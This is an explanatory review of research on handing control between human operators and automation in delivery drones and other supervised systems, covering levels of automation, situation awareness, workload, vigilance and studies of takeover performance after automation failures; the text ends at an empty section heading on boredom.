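# Handing control between human operators and automation in drones and other supervised systems

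## How control is shared between an operator and a drone's automation

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Its computers do most of the flying, while a remote operator sets the destination, watches the flight and steps in when something goes wrong. A handover is any change in who controls the task. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were examining handovers long before delivery drones existed, in airliner cockpits, power plants and undersea robots, and later in cars. They want to know how well people perform around a handover and which designs make it safer.

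Suppose a delivery drone leaves its depot with a parcel for a customer 8 km away, flying itself at an airspeed of 15 metres per second. After 5 km it meets a headwind of 10 metres per second. Its ground speed drops to 5 metres per second, so the last 3 km will take ten minutes instead of a little over three, and the battery has nine minutes left. The software sends an operator in a control room the message "Strong headwind, destination out of range, take control."

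With the wind behind it, the drone would cover the 5 km back to the depot in 200 seconds. But if it keeps flying forward while the operator decides, the depot will be out of reach as well in a little under five minutes. The time budget is this interval from the request to the moment when action comes too late.

The flight is invented, but the conditions in it are ordinary. Kaliardos, Holbrook and Hobbs (2024) point out in *Identifying Human Factors Research for Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Advanced Air Mobility* that flying low leaves pilots less time to react, and that small aircraft are vulnerable to "microweather", the local wind and turbulence around buildings and terrain. A bad gust beside a tower could leave the pilot a few seconds instead of five minutes.

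### Three loops, and where the operator enters them

A control loop measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The drone runs several at once, one inside another. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. Sensors estimate how far it is tilting, and the computer adjusts the motors many times a second to produce the tilt it needs. The next loop follows the route, correcting errors in position by changing the target tilt. The outermost loop concerns the mission, meaning where to go, with what parcel and on how much battery. The National Academies describe a similar hierarchy for groups of uncrewed vehicles, with flight control and vehicle management on board each vehicle and mission management at least partly elsewhere.

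In the headwind, the two inner loops are working properly. The route loop commands more forward tilt and the stability loop supplies it. But the battery can no longer power the whole mission, so the operator's first job is to decide what to do, which may not require skilled flying.

An operator can fly a drone by stick, by waypoint, or by goal. Flying by stick means watching the aircraft or its video and steering it directly. On a typical multirotor, the computer still runs the innermost control loop, because nobody can set four motor speeds by hand fast enough. Flying by waypoint means placing points on a map for the autopilot to follow. *Fundamentals of Small Unmanned Aircraft Flight* (Barton, 2012) described free, open-source autopilots that could already do this. Flying by goal means stating the result, such as "bring the parcel back", and leaving the route to the software.

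Many larger drones have no control stick. Delay and dropouts on the radio link make it unsafe to close the innermost control loop from the ground, and Kaliardos and colleagues note that a remote pilot may only be able to send commands to an autopilot, not set the bank angle directly. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large fixed-wing drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. The pilots commonly said that they had to keep relying on the automation when something went wrong, because they could not fly the aircraft manually. For these pilots, a takeover (a handover from automation to a human) means giving the automation different commands.

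In this kind of work, called supervisory control, the automation does the moment-to-moment flying while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists five roles for the supervisor, drawn from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and usually performed in this order: planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. The operator of the delivery drone planned the route and loaded it before take-off, has been monitoring since, and must now intervene. Poor planning makes the later roles harder. If the plan had included a wind limit and a landing site halfway, the operator might not have received the message.

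*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes two ways a driver and a car's automation can divide control. In traded control, they take turns. In shared control, both act on the car at once, for example by applying force to the same steering wheel. The same distinction applies to the delivery drone, whose operator and automation trade control of the mission. If the operator then flies the drone by stick, they share control of the flying, because the computer keeps the aircraft level while the operator commands it.

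### What reaches the control station

A typical control station shows a map with the route and the aircraft's position, figures for height, speed and battery, the state of the radio link, a list of warnings, and often camera video. Most remote pilots have no other information about the flight. A pilot on board also hears the engine, feels vibration and acceleration, and senses turns through the inner ear. Kaliardos and colleagues observe that these cues stay useful even in cloud, when the pilot can see nothing through the windows, and that nobody has catalogued them in detail, perhaps because designers could always assume a pilot would have them.

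In the headwind flight, a pilot on board would have felt the buffeting well before any range calculation turned red. The remote operator sees the ground-speed figure fall from 15 to 5 only if they are looking at it. Pilots interviewed by Grindley and colleagues described a similar problem with their own aircraft. Some had also worked as safety pilots near the runway, and said that hearing the drone helped them notice a change and choose what to do. Grindley and colleagues cite a 2004 eye-tracking study by Tvaryanas, in which drone pilots without non-visual cues scanned their engine instruments less. Without sound, remote operators may therefore lose both a warning and a prompt to check their instruments.

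Operators also have reason to doubt what their screens show. One former cockpit pilot complained that every reading arrived through "a series of computers, conversions, operating systems". When a sensor or link stops updating, the display can keep showing the last number, so a frozen altitude looks the same as a steady one.

### Four stages, ten levels

Calling a drone automated leaves open what the automation does about the wind. The usual vocabulary for describing this began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote submersibles and their arms and gave the field a ten-step scale of authority between person and computer. The table follows the later version that Chen and colleagues adapt, with the headwind flight as the example.

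| Level | Who decides and acts | In the headwind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything | The operator notices the battery problem and works out a response alone |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | The screen shows every reachable landing site, plus turning back |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list | The screen shows turning back and the two nearest sites |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen recommends turning back |
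| 5 | The computer acts if the operator approves | The drone turns when the operator presses "accept" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes in time | The drone turns after 20 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the operator as necessary | The drone turns and a message follows |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs only on request | The reason appears if the operator opens the log |
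| 9 | The computer acts and informs only if its own rules call for it | A message may or may not appear |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the operator | The drone turns and accepts no other command |

At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves (management by consent), whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action (management by exception). The scale is also less uniform than its numbering suggests, because the levels up to 6 differ in who chooses the action, while levels 7 to 9 differ in how much the operator finds out after the computer has chosen.

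A single scale has a further weakness, which is that a drone can be highly automated at measuring the wind and not automated at all in deciding what to do about it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level:

- Gathering information: measuring wind, position and battery charge.
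- Analysing it: predicting how much charge will remain at the customer's door.
- Choosing: picking between pressing on, turning back and landing early.
- Acting: flying the chosen route.

The model was meant as a design tool. A designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then asks how it will affect the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skills. The designer next considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

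The degree of automation depends on which stages are automated and at what level. Design A, for example, measures the wind and battery, shows the figures, and flies to whatever waypoint the operator enters. It scores high at gathering information and acting, but low at analysis and choosing. Design B adds a range prediction and a recommendation, which raise analysis to high and choosing to medium. B has the higher degree because it matches A at two stages and exceeds it at the other two. Design C turns back unless the operator vetoes it, but the operator must type in the wind from a weather service. It ranks above B at choosing and below it at gathering information, and no formula determines which has the higher degree overall. Researchers generally treat automation of the later stages as the higher degree, which would put C above B, but this is a convention for ordering designs and has no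 unit of measurement. A claim that "more automation" helped or hurt is easiest to trust when one design tested matches or exceeds the other at every stage, as B does with A.

A more basic objection is that models built on the stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. In an exchange, the human factors researchers Jamieson, Skraaning and David Kaber agree on this, and agree that the gap between prediction and observation is frustrating. An operator whose drone has a failing battery doesn't necessarily gather information, analyse it, choose an action and then act; they may start a turn and work out the reason on the way. The four stages are still a good way to describe a machine, but they need testing as a theory of the person supervising it.

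### Kinds of handover

According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, the "handover problem" arises in vehicles that are highly but not fully automated, since a fully automated one would never need its driver to take back control. Drones that can call on an operator have the same problem.

Handovers differ in direction, in whether the human or the automation starts them, and in whether they are planned. A takeover moves control to the human, and a delegation moves it to the automation. Combining these three distinctions gives eight kinds of handover.

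| | Planned | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, operator starts | The operator flies the final descent by stick, as briefed | The operator spots a storm ahead and steers off the route |
| Takeover, automation starts | The drone stops above the garden and waits for the operator to guide it down | The headwind message |
| Delegation, operator starts | The operator engages the route after take-off | The operator hands back the flying to read an emergency checklist |
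| Delegation, automation starts | The drone resumes its route when a manual segment ends | The radio link fails and the drone begins its stored route home |

Aviation regulators use "handover" more narrowly. According to Kaliardos and colleagues, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, uses it only for passing an aircraft from one control station to another, and calls a change of radio link a "switchover".

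What an operator does after a takeover seems to depend on who started it. Grindley and colleagues asked each of nine pilots to describe one incident in which the pilot started the takeover and one in which the system did. Of the takeovers that pilots started, three were to avoid weather, three dealt with a fault the system had not yet reported, two corrected a mistaken input, and one avoided other aircraft. The takeovers that the system started all followed equipment failures: four air data sensors, a generator, an engine, a battery sensor, an inertial measurement unit and a communications link. In describing these, the pilots talked proportionately more about diagnosis, because they had to find the cause of a warning before they could choose a response. In describing the takeovers they had started, they talked more about watching their surroundings, which fits the number of those incidents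 that involved weather.

The researchers asked for one incident of each kind, which produced the even split, and excluded any that ended in a crash, so these counts don't show how often each kind occurs. Still, no pilot described the system warning them about weather. On these aircraft, a person would more likely have been the first to notice the wind in the headwind flight. When a drone detects the problem first, the operator has to interpret a message about it instead of spotting it.

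### Measuring the operator

Three properties of the operator come up in almost every experiment on handovers.

Chen and colleagues describe the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the headwind, an operator with all three would see that ground speed is 5, understand that the wind is the cause, and foresee that the battery will run out before the drone reaches the customer. At a National Academies workshop in 2018, Endsley said decades of research show that adding automation, and making it more reliable, leaves operators less likely to have the awareness they need to take over.

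In the best-known test of an operator's situation awareness, the experimenter freezes a simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as what the battery level is and whether the drone will arrive. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's log, so the score does not depend on the operator's opinion of themselves. But it does depend partly on memory. An operator who knows exactly where to find the battery level but hasn't memorised it scores badly, and might still fly perfectly well. Repeated questions also teach people what to watch, and the test can't be used in real flights because they can't be frozen. Self-rating scales avoid the interruption and work after real missions, but they have a worse flaw. An operator who has missed a fall in ground speed doesn't know it, and will rate their own awareness as good.

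Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to what the operator can give. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100, sometimes weighting each by how much it mattered to the person. Because people usually fill it in after the task, the score can miss a short peak. If an operator's workload was 20 for 29 minutes of a half-hour shift and 95 for the other minute, an accurate average would be only 22.5. A low rating also doesn't guarantee good performance. In a simulator study that Chen and colleagues review, operators who could veto otherwise automatic actions reported lower workload, but their performance got worse.

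Task engagement is how far the operator is attending to the task and thinking about it. It differs from workload, because an operator with little to do on a quiet flight may still be following it closely, or their mind may be elsewhere. Questionnaires ask people how absorbed they were, with the usual limits of self-report. Eye tracking follows attention continuously without questions by recording where someone looks, for how long and in what order, but it cannot show whether they took anything in. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people monitored video from an air and a ground vehicle, and also had to report whenever a target icon they had already found changed position on a map. They missed most of the changes, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. Eye tracking might have recorded a glance at the map each time, even though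 they had not noticed the change.

These measures have different weaknesses, so a result deserves more weight if it appears both in operators' answers to questions asked while the screen is frozen and in how well they take over control than if it is based on ratings alone.

### How much of the evidence concerns drones

*Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation* (Grindley, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review carried out with drone deliveries in mind. The reviewers read 188 publications in full and kept 52, covering drones, crewed flight, healthcare, shipping, robotics and air traffic control. The remedies in those papers fell into four groups: better interfaces, training, changes to the automation itself, and changes to the organisation around it. The reviewers called the literature small and concluded that the benefits of these remedies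 for drones need to be better understood.

The same research group has since added the nine interviews and a survey. In *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 drone operators. Those with at least 100 hours in crewed aircraft were no less inclined than the others to trust automation in general, but they rated drone systems as clearly less trustworthy. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether those operators would handle the headwind message differently.

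Much of the detailed evidence on takeovers therefore has to come from other machines, especially cars, and it applies imperfectly to drones. A driver who gets a takeover request sits in the vehicle, feels it move and can reach the wheel, while a drone operator works through a screen and a delayed link and may not have a control stick.

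## What more automation gains in routine flight and costs when it fails

Suppose the company that runs the headwind drone is choosing between design A and design B, which adds a range prediction and a recommendation. B should be the better system on most days, because the operator reads a recommendation instead of working out how far the drone can fly on its remaining battery. But the prediction will eventually be wrong, and an operator who has stopped doing that calculation may take longer to notice than one who still does it.

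Many human factors researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine performance and lower workload wherever people supervise machines. They also expect it to worsen situation awareness and leave people performing worse when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

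Wickens illustrates this tradeoff with an experiment on a simulated NASA robotic arm, which is hard to steer because the operator has to combine three camera views. People moved the arm to a target by hand, by hand with an orange line showing the path to follow, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They had hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning that the arm was close to a hazard. The autopilot gave the fastest and most accurate results when the line was right, but people using it did worst when the line was wrong, as measured by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden space. The line without the autopilot helped in the routine trials and did little harm in the seventh.

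### Pooling eighteen studies

The main evidence that the pattern is general is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They searched the literature from 1990 onwards and found eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation and measured their effect on performance, workload or awareness.

Few of the 18 studies reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each study, they ranked the designs by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom, and then ranked the results, treating two designs as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every step up goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. They then averaged the taus across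 studies.

| Measure | Average tau | Studies in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | +0.51 | 12 of 16 |
| Performance on that task after the automation failed | −0.34 | 5 of 9 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | −0.24 | 6 of 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 5 of 11 |

The routine benefit is well supported. The other three effects appeared in only about half the studies that looked for them, and the workload average just missed conventional statistical significance. Two studies found that workload rose with automation. Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far they move, so an average of −0.34 could describe takeovers that are a second slower or a minute slower.

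The awareness figure needs particular care because it combines direct tests, such as questions asked while the simulator is frozen, with errors that the researchers took as signs of poor awareness, such as following wrong advice. An operator who follows wrong advice may have lost track of the situation, but may also have understood it and judged the advice good enough. Counting such errors as lost awareness also makes it harder to show that lost awareness causes them.

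How badly a failure hurt performance seemed to depend heavily on which stage of the task the automation had reached. Six studies compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps to choose an action. In these studies, the average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people remember better what they have worked out for themselves, so choosing each action keeps an operator familiar with the state of the system. For the delivery drone, this would mean that adding a range prediction to design A is fairly safe, but that the recommendation makes a wrong prediction hard to recover from.

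That −0.90 has become influential, but little evidence supports it. Judging from the figures for each study, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey, Onnasch and their colleague Reichenbach. The explanation is plausible and the robotic arm results fit it, but two experiments from one group can't establish a general boundary.

The meta-analysis offers no support for a safe middle setting, since the risk seemed to rise with each step up in automation. Some earlier experiments had suggested that a medium level could improve routine performance while still letting operators take over well when the automation failed. Where a good takeover matters, the meta-analysis recommends keeping the operator involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

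### Twelve seconds in simulated air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared automation on either side of this boundary in a much larger experiment. In it, 204 students managed a simulated sector of airspace that usually held about eight aircraft. They accepted aircraft entering the sector, handed off those leaving it, and looked for conflicts, meaning pairs that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

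For half the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones to separate. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. In both conditions, it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly (80%) across three half-hour sessions and missed the same six, which the students had to find and resolve without help.

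Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve a missed conflict, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. They didn't resolve significantly fewer conflicts (p = 0.14). The times cover only resolved conflicts, so they leave out the worst outcomes, in which nobody intervened. A 12-second delay matters more when the operator has less time. The operator in the headwind flight has nearly five minutes and could probably still respond in time, but beside a tower in a strong gust, the delay could exceed the time available.

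The experiment covers only part of the claimed trade-off, because the researchers measured neither situation awareness nor how well students detected conflicts while the automation was working. Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms and tended to report higher workload, though the workload difference was not significant. Students trusted the higher degree of automation considerably more, even though both versions missed the same conflicts. Perhaps the lower version seemed less accurate because it kept highlighting aircraft that were in no danger.

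Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether an operator's state predicts a poor takeover. They paused the task every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and task engagement from 1 to 10. They then compared each student's last two ratings before a failure with that student's average.

With both conditions combined, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each one-point rise in workload and by a factor of 1.40 for each one-point rise in fatigue. They rose by a factor of 1.36 for each one-point rise in trust. Students who were more tired than the others also resolved fewer missed conflicts. None of the four ratings predicted how quickly students responded.

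These results do not fit well with an earlier study by the same group, from 2022, in which 102 students used the same higher degree of automation. The table compares what followed when each rating rose one point above a student's own average.

| Rating | 2022, higher automation | 2025, higher automation | 2025, lower automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | No effect | Odds of resolving the conflict 1.51 times lower | Odds 2.02 times lower, and response 5.76 seconds slower |
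| Fatigue | Response 5.24 seconds faster, but only in students with low fatigue overall | No effect | Odds 1.71 times lower |
| Trust | Slower response, by 9.79 seconds in students with high trust overall | No effect | Odds 1.54 times higher |
| Task engagement | Not measured | No effect | No effect |

Neither 2022 effect appeared again under the same automation, and the workload effect found in 2025 had been absent in 2022. The two 2025 columns look different, but allowing the relationships to vary with the degree of automation did not improve the model's predictions of takeovers. The only result for engagement was a difference between students. With the higher automation, those who were more engaged than the rest of the sample responded 3.39 seconds faster per point of engagement.

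The combined analysis also tested 24 possible effects of the ratings. Four passed the usual significance threshold, all of them effects on whether students resolved the conflict. About one would be expected to pass by chance, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. Still, the failed replications make these ratings a weak basis for a system that changes its automation when the operator is struggling (discussed in a later section).

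Griffiths and colleagues now call their earlier finding on trust counterintuitive. They suggest that trust can rise because operators get better at predicting what the automation will do, which may explain the reversal. An operator who knows what the automation tends to miss can trust it and still catch its mistakes.

### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Students who learn a task in an afternoon are poor stand-ins for licensed professionals. One of the four studies gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which used working air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

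Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that practitioners can use the idea. They cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written cockpit policies around explicit levels of automation. With experience, several of those airlines concluded that cockpit automation did not fall into ordered levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off in many combinations. Those airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

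The two researchers' own evidence comes from an experiment in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, described in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system using a computerised procedure system, which offered manual operation and three degrees of automation. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. The crews' measured awareness of the plant rose with the degree of automation, while their workload and their handling of the failure did not change. Under the trade-off, crews with more automation should have known less about the plant and handled the valve worse.

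Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not tested the trade-off, because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault should help the crew deal with it, and a more automated aid might help more. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to shut down or recommend a wrong step.

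They also disputed the awareness measure, which had operators judge after each scenario which of the plant's readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and needs to know whether it is open to take over. Similarly, an operator in the headwind flight could know that ground speed matters but not notice that it has fallen to 5 metres per second.

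Both objections seem right to the extent that the experiment can't refute the predicted harm from an automation failure. But it does show that more automation needn't make a trained crew worse at handling a fault in the equipment they supervise.

The other criticisms concern how much the absence of an effect can prove. Each condition had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The researchers also did not measure routine performance, so they could not have observed a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. The operators rated themselves as more out of the loop at higher levels of automation, as the trade-off predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed. The ratings deserve more weight, because self-ratings usually mislead by leaving out problems people failed to notice,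 and these professionals were reporting a problem that the performance measures had not picked up.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss a null result as uninformative, and suspected that any trade-off outside the laboratory is trivially small. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown whether the trade-off holds in complex real work.

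### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve led to a broader one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined the term either too narrowly or too broadly. They use three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out.

If the delivery drone's range software crashes, the operator loses a function for no visible reason. Most experiments simulate something like this. If the wind sensor instead reads too low, the software works as designed but recommends continuing the flight. Skraaning and Jamieson call this a systemic failure. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the aircraft's automation acted on bad sensor data, are another example. Skraaning and Jamieson separately classify cases in which a person can't follow what the machine is doing,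 such as when a drone changes mode without making this clear.

The wider definition doesn't settle the nuclear dispute, because a stuck valve would count as a systemic failure of the procedure system only if it misled or disabled that system, and Wickens and colleagues describe a fault confined to the plant. But the definition does expose a gap in the evidence. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed experiments on driving automation and found only two that used a systemic failure. It may be harder to notice when a drone acts on a bad reading as if it were correct than when it stops advising, but the experiments described here don't measure how much harder.

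Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it is working as designed and still leading the aircraft into danger. This would make the definition of failure less important to a designer, who has to show the operator the wind reading whether or not the event counts as a failure.

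Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the harm done when automation fails. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment had little chance to learn when the automation would miss a conflict. An experienced drone operator may know that range predictions are poor in gusty weather and check them more often on those days.

### Costs when nothing has failed

In a drone-routing experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009), more automation was associated with worse routine performance, contrary to the trade-off's premise that automation helps while it works. The tau for routine performance was −0.82, the only negative one in the meta-analysis. Participants supervised one or three simulated drones and planned routes with three levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) explain in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* that participants took longest with the high level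 because the routing aid sometimes made mistakes and they spent time checking its suggestions.

The experiment's results therefore conflict with the claimed benefit of automation, but the experiment did not test the claimed harm when automation fails. The results also suggest that the trade-off depends on how people use the aid. Operators who check every recommendation lose much of the time the aid saves, but they have a good chance of catching bad recommendations that they would miss if they never checked. The time saved may also improve performance on another task. In a later experiment on the same simulator, participants with high automation did better at analysing images, probably because they had more time for it.

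A recent study of a robotic arm shows a different drawback in routine use, which depends on how precise the work has to be. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people in virtual reality headsets move rocks from a simulated lunar surface to a platform. In one condition, participants steered the arm by joystick throughout. In the other, they selected a rock by looking at it and pressing a button, and the arm picked it up by itself. They then chose where to put it in the same way.

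The automated method cut the average time per rock from 47.65 to 18.43 seconds and the average workload score from 32.54 to 18.26. When people also had to respond to spoken alerts, their handling of the rocks slowed less, on average, with the automated method than with the joystick.

Which method placed the rocks more accurately depended on the size of the target.

| | Joystick | Automated |
|---|---|---|
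| Average error, anywhere on a 30 cm platform | 7.50 cm | 6.29 cm |
| Average error, inside a marked 10 cm square | 2.43 cm | 4.12 cm |
| Rocks placed successfully on the platform | 144 of 144 | 144 of 144 |
| Rocks placed successfully in the square | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

On the open platform, the automation was faster and more accurate than people using a joystick. With the small square it was still faster, but it failed 18 times, compared with 9 for people using a joystick. The rocks were 5 to 10 cm across, so there was little room for error. A person using a joystick could see the rock drifting off target and correct it before letting go, whereas the automated arm went to the point the person had been looking at when they pressed the button.

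The automation never failed in these trials, so they aren't evidence about takeovers after a failure. They do show that the better way to divide the work can change within a single job. He and colleagues suggest letting the automation handle pickup and carrying, with the operator able to take over for the final placement. A delivery drone could similarly fly itself to the address and alert an operator only if the parcel has to land on a doorstep instead of a lawn.

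### How rare failures have to be

Even if the trade-off is real, a company may be better off accepting it, as long as failures are rare enough. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Let *g* be what the higher degree of automation gains over the lower one on a flight where the automation works. Let *l* be the extra loss it causes on a flight where the automation fails, in the same units, and let *p* be the probability of failure on any one flight. The higher degree pays on average if

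(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*

which rearranges to

*p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose that design B saves one minute of an operator's time on a normal flight, so *g* = 1, and that each failure loses the equivalent of 99 more minutes under B than under A. The break-even probability is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Over 1,000 flights with B, 5 failures would leave the company 500 minutes ahead (995 gained and 495 lost), while 20 failures would leave it 1,000 minutes behind (980 gained and 1,980 lost).

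The same calculation applies to the air traffic experiment. Six missed conflicts at 12.1 extra seconds each add up to about 73 seconds. To make up for this, the higher automation would have needed to save about 3 seconds on each of the 24 conflicts it handled correctly. It very likely did, since students had nothing to do for those 24. But a second of delay while two aircraft converge is worse than a second of routine work. Whether the higher automation is better overall depends mostly on how much worse, which is a judgement about safety that can't be made from timings alone.

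The formula also treats *p* and *l* as independent, but making failures rarer may make each one worse. Wickens argues that people handle the first failure after a long reliable run especially badly because they aren't expecting it. Operators pay less attention to a system that never seems to need it, for reasons the next section explains, and their manual skills fade without practice. Engineers tend to remove the common faults first, so the remaining failures may be stranger and harder to diagnose.

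If engineers cut the failure rate in the example from 1% to 0.1% and *l* stays at 99, design B becomes much better than A. If *l* rises to 999 over the same period, the break-even probability also falls to 0.1%, and B is again no better than A. The experiments above don't show that *l* rises this steeply, and none of them measured it at a realistic failure rate. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study met a failure about every 15 minutes, while an operator of a mature delivery service might go months without one.

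However, *l* can only rise so far. It is the difference in the harm a failure does under the two designs, so it can't exceed the harm of the worst possible outcome, such as losing the drone and injuring someone below. Once operators using design B can't save any of the flights on which it fails, making failures rarer is a clear gain. The difficult range comes earlier, when the automation works often enough that operators stop expecting it to fail, but still fails often enough for their response to matter.

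## How operators lose attention and skill while automation flies

When the headwind message arrives, the operator may have watched three hours of uneventful flights and may not have calculated a drone's range by hand for a year. The uneventful hours affect the operator's attention and knowledge of this flight, while the lack of practice affects their ability to respond.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants with some examples from cockpits, described both problems. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches for faults and takes over when one appears. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary control because something is already wrong, but the operator has had less practice than someone who controls the process all day.

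Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, yet they still ask a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge thought the operator could only judge whether a decision looked acceptable, since nobody can follow the computer's rules in real time.

Researchers have since identified several processes that take an operator out of the loop. They often occur together, but distinguishing them helps because a remedy for one can make another worse.

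### Watching instead of deciding

According to Bainbridge, people who run a plant by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than a list of readings, and use them to judge what to expect next. Building up this knowledge takes time, and some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over from automation at once has to make decisions with much less information.

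Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then without it after it failed. Those with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people took in information without having to do anything with it.

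Their explanation resembles Onnasch and colleagues' suggestion that people remember best what they have worked out for themselves. In the headwind flight, an operator who had drawn the route would probably remember the playing field at the halfway point. If the software drew the route, the operator may have seen the same field on the map but not remember it.

Experiments with air traffic controllers offer some support. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews two of them. In one, controllers who watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In the other, controllers who only monitored were slower to answer questions about the traffic, and recalled less of it as it grew heavier. But controllers watching a recording know they can't change anything, so they may also have been trying less hard.

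### Vigilance over a two-hour watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which leaves the problem of who notices when an alarm stops working.

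Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it becomes too large to correct, as Bainbridge pointed out. In the headwind, the drone leans further into the wind and stays exactly on its route, so an operator looking only at the map would see no sign of trouble except the drone's low speed.

The half-hour limit seems to depend on the task. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with about two small tasks a minute. In the harder task, the software marked tanks in a photograph as enemies, and the student had to check the marks before authorising or refusing a strike. The easier task was counting green diamonds on a map. The software's recommendations were correct 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% for the rest.

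Students' task engagement fell by 1.31 standard deviations over the session, a very large drop. With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held for about 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software, and students kept up the counting task better than the tank task.

The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and the late recovery probably reflects a final effort. If exhaustion alone had reduced their capacity to pay attention over the two hours, a final effort should not have restored it. Wohleber and colleagues think that exhaustion and falling motivation both contributed to the decline, and that motivation compensated for the exhaustion at the end. Operators on a real shift have no such end point to work toward on each flight.

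### Boredom in a four-hour session

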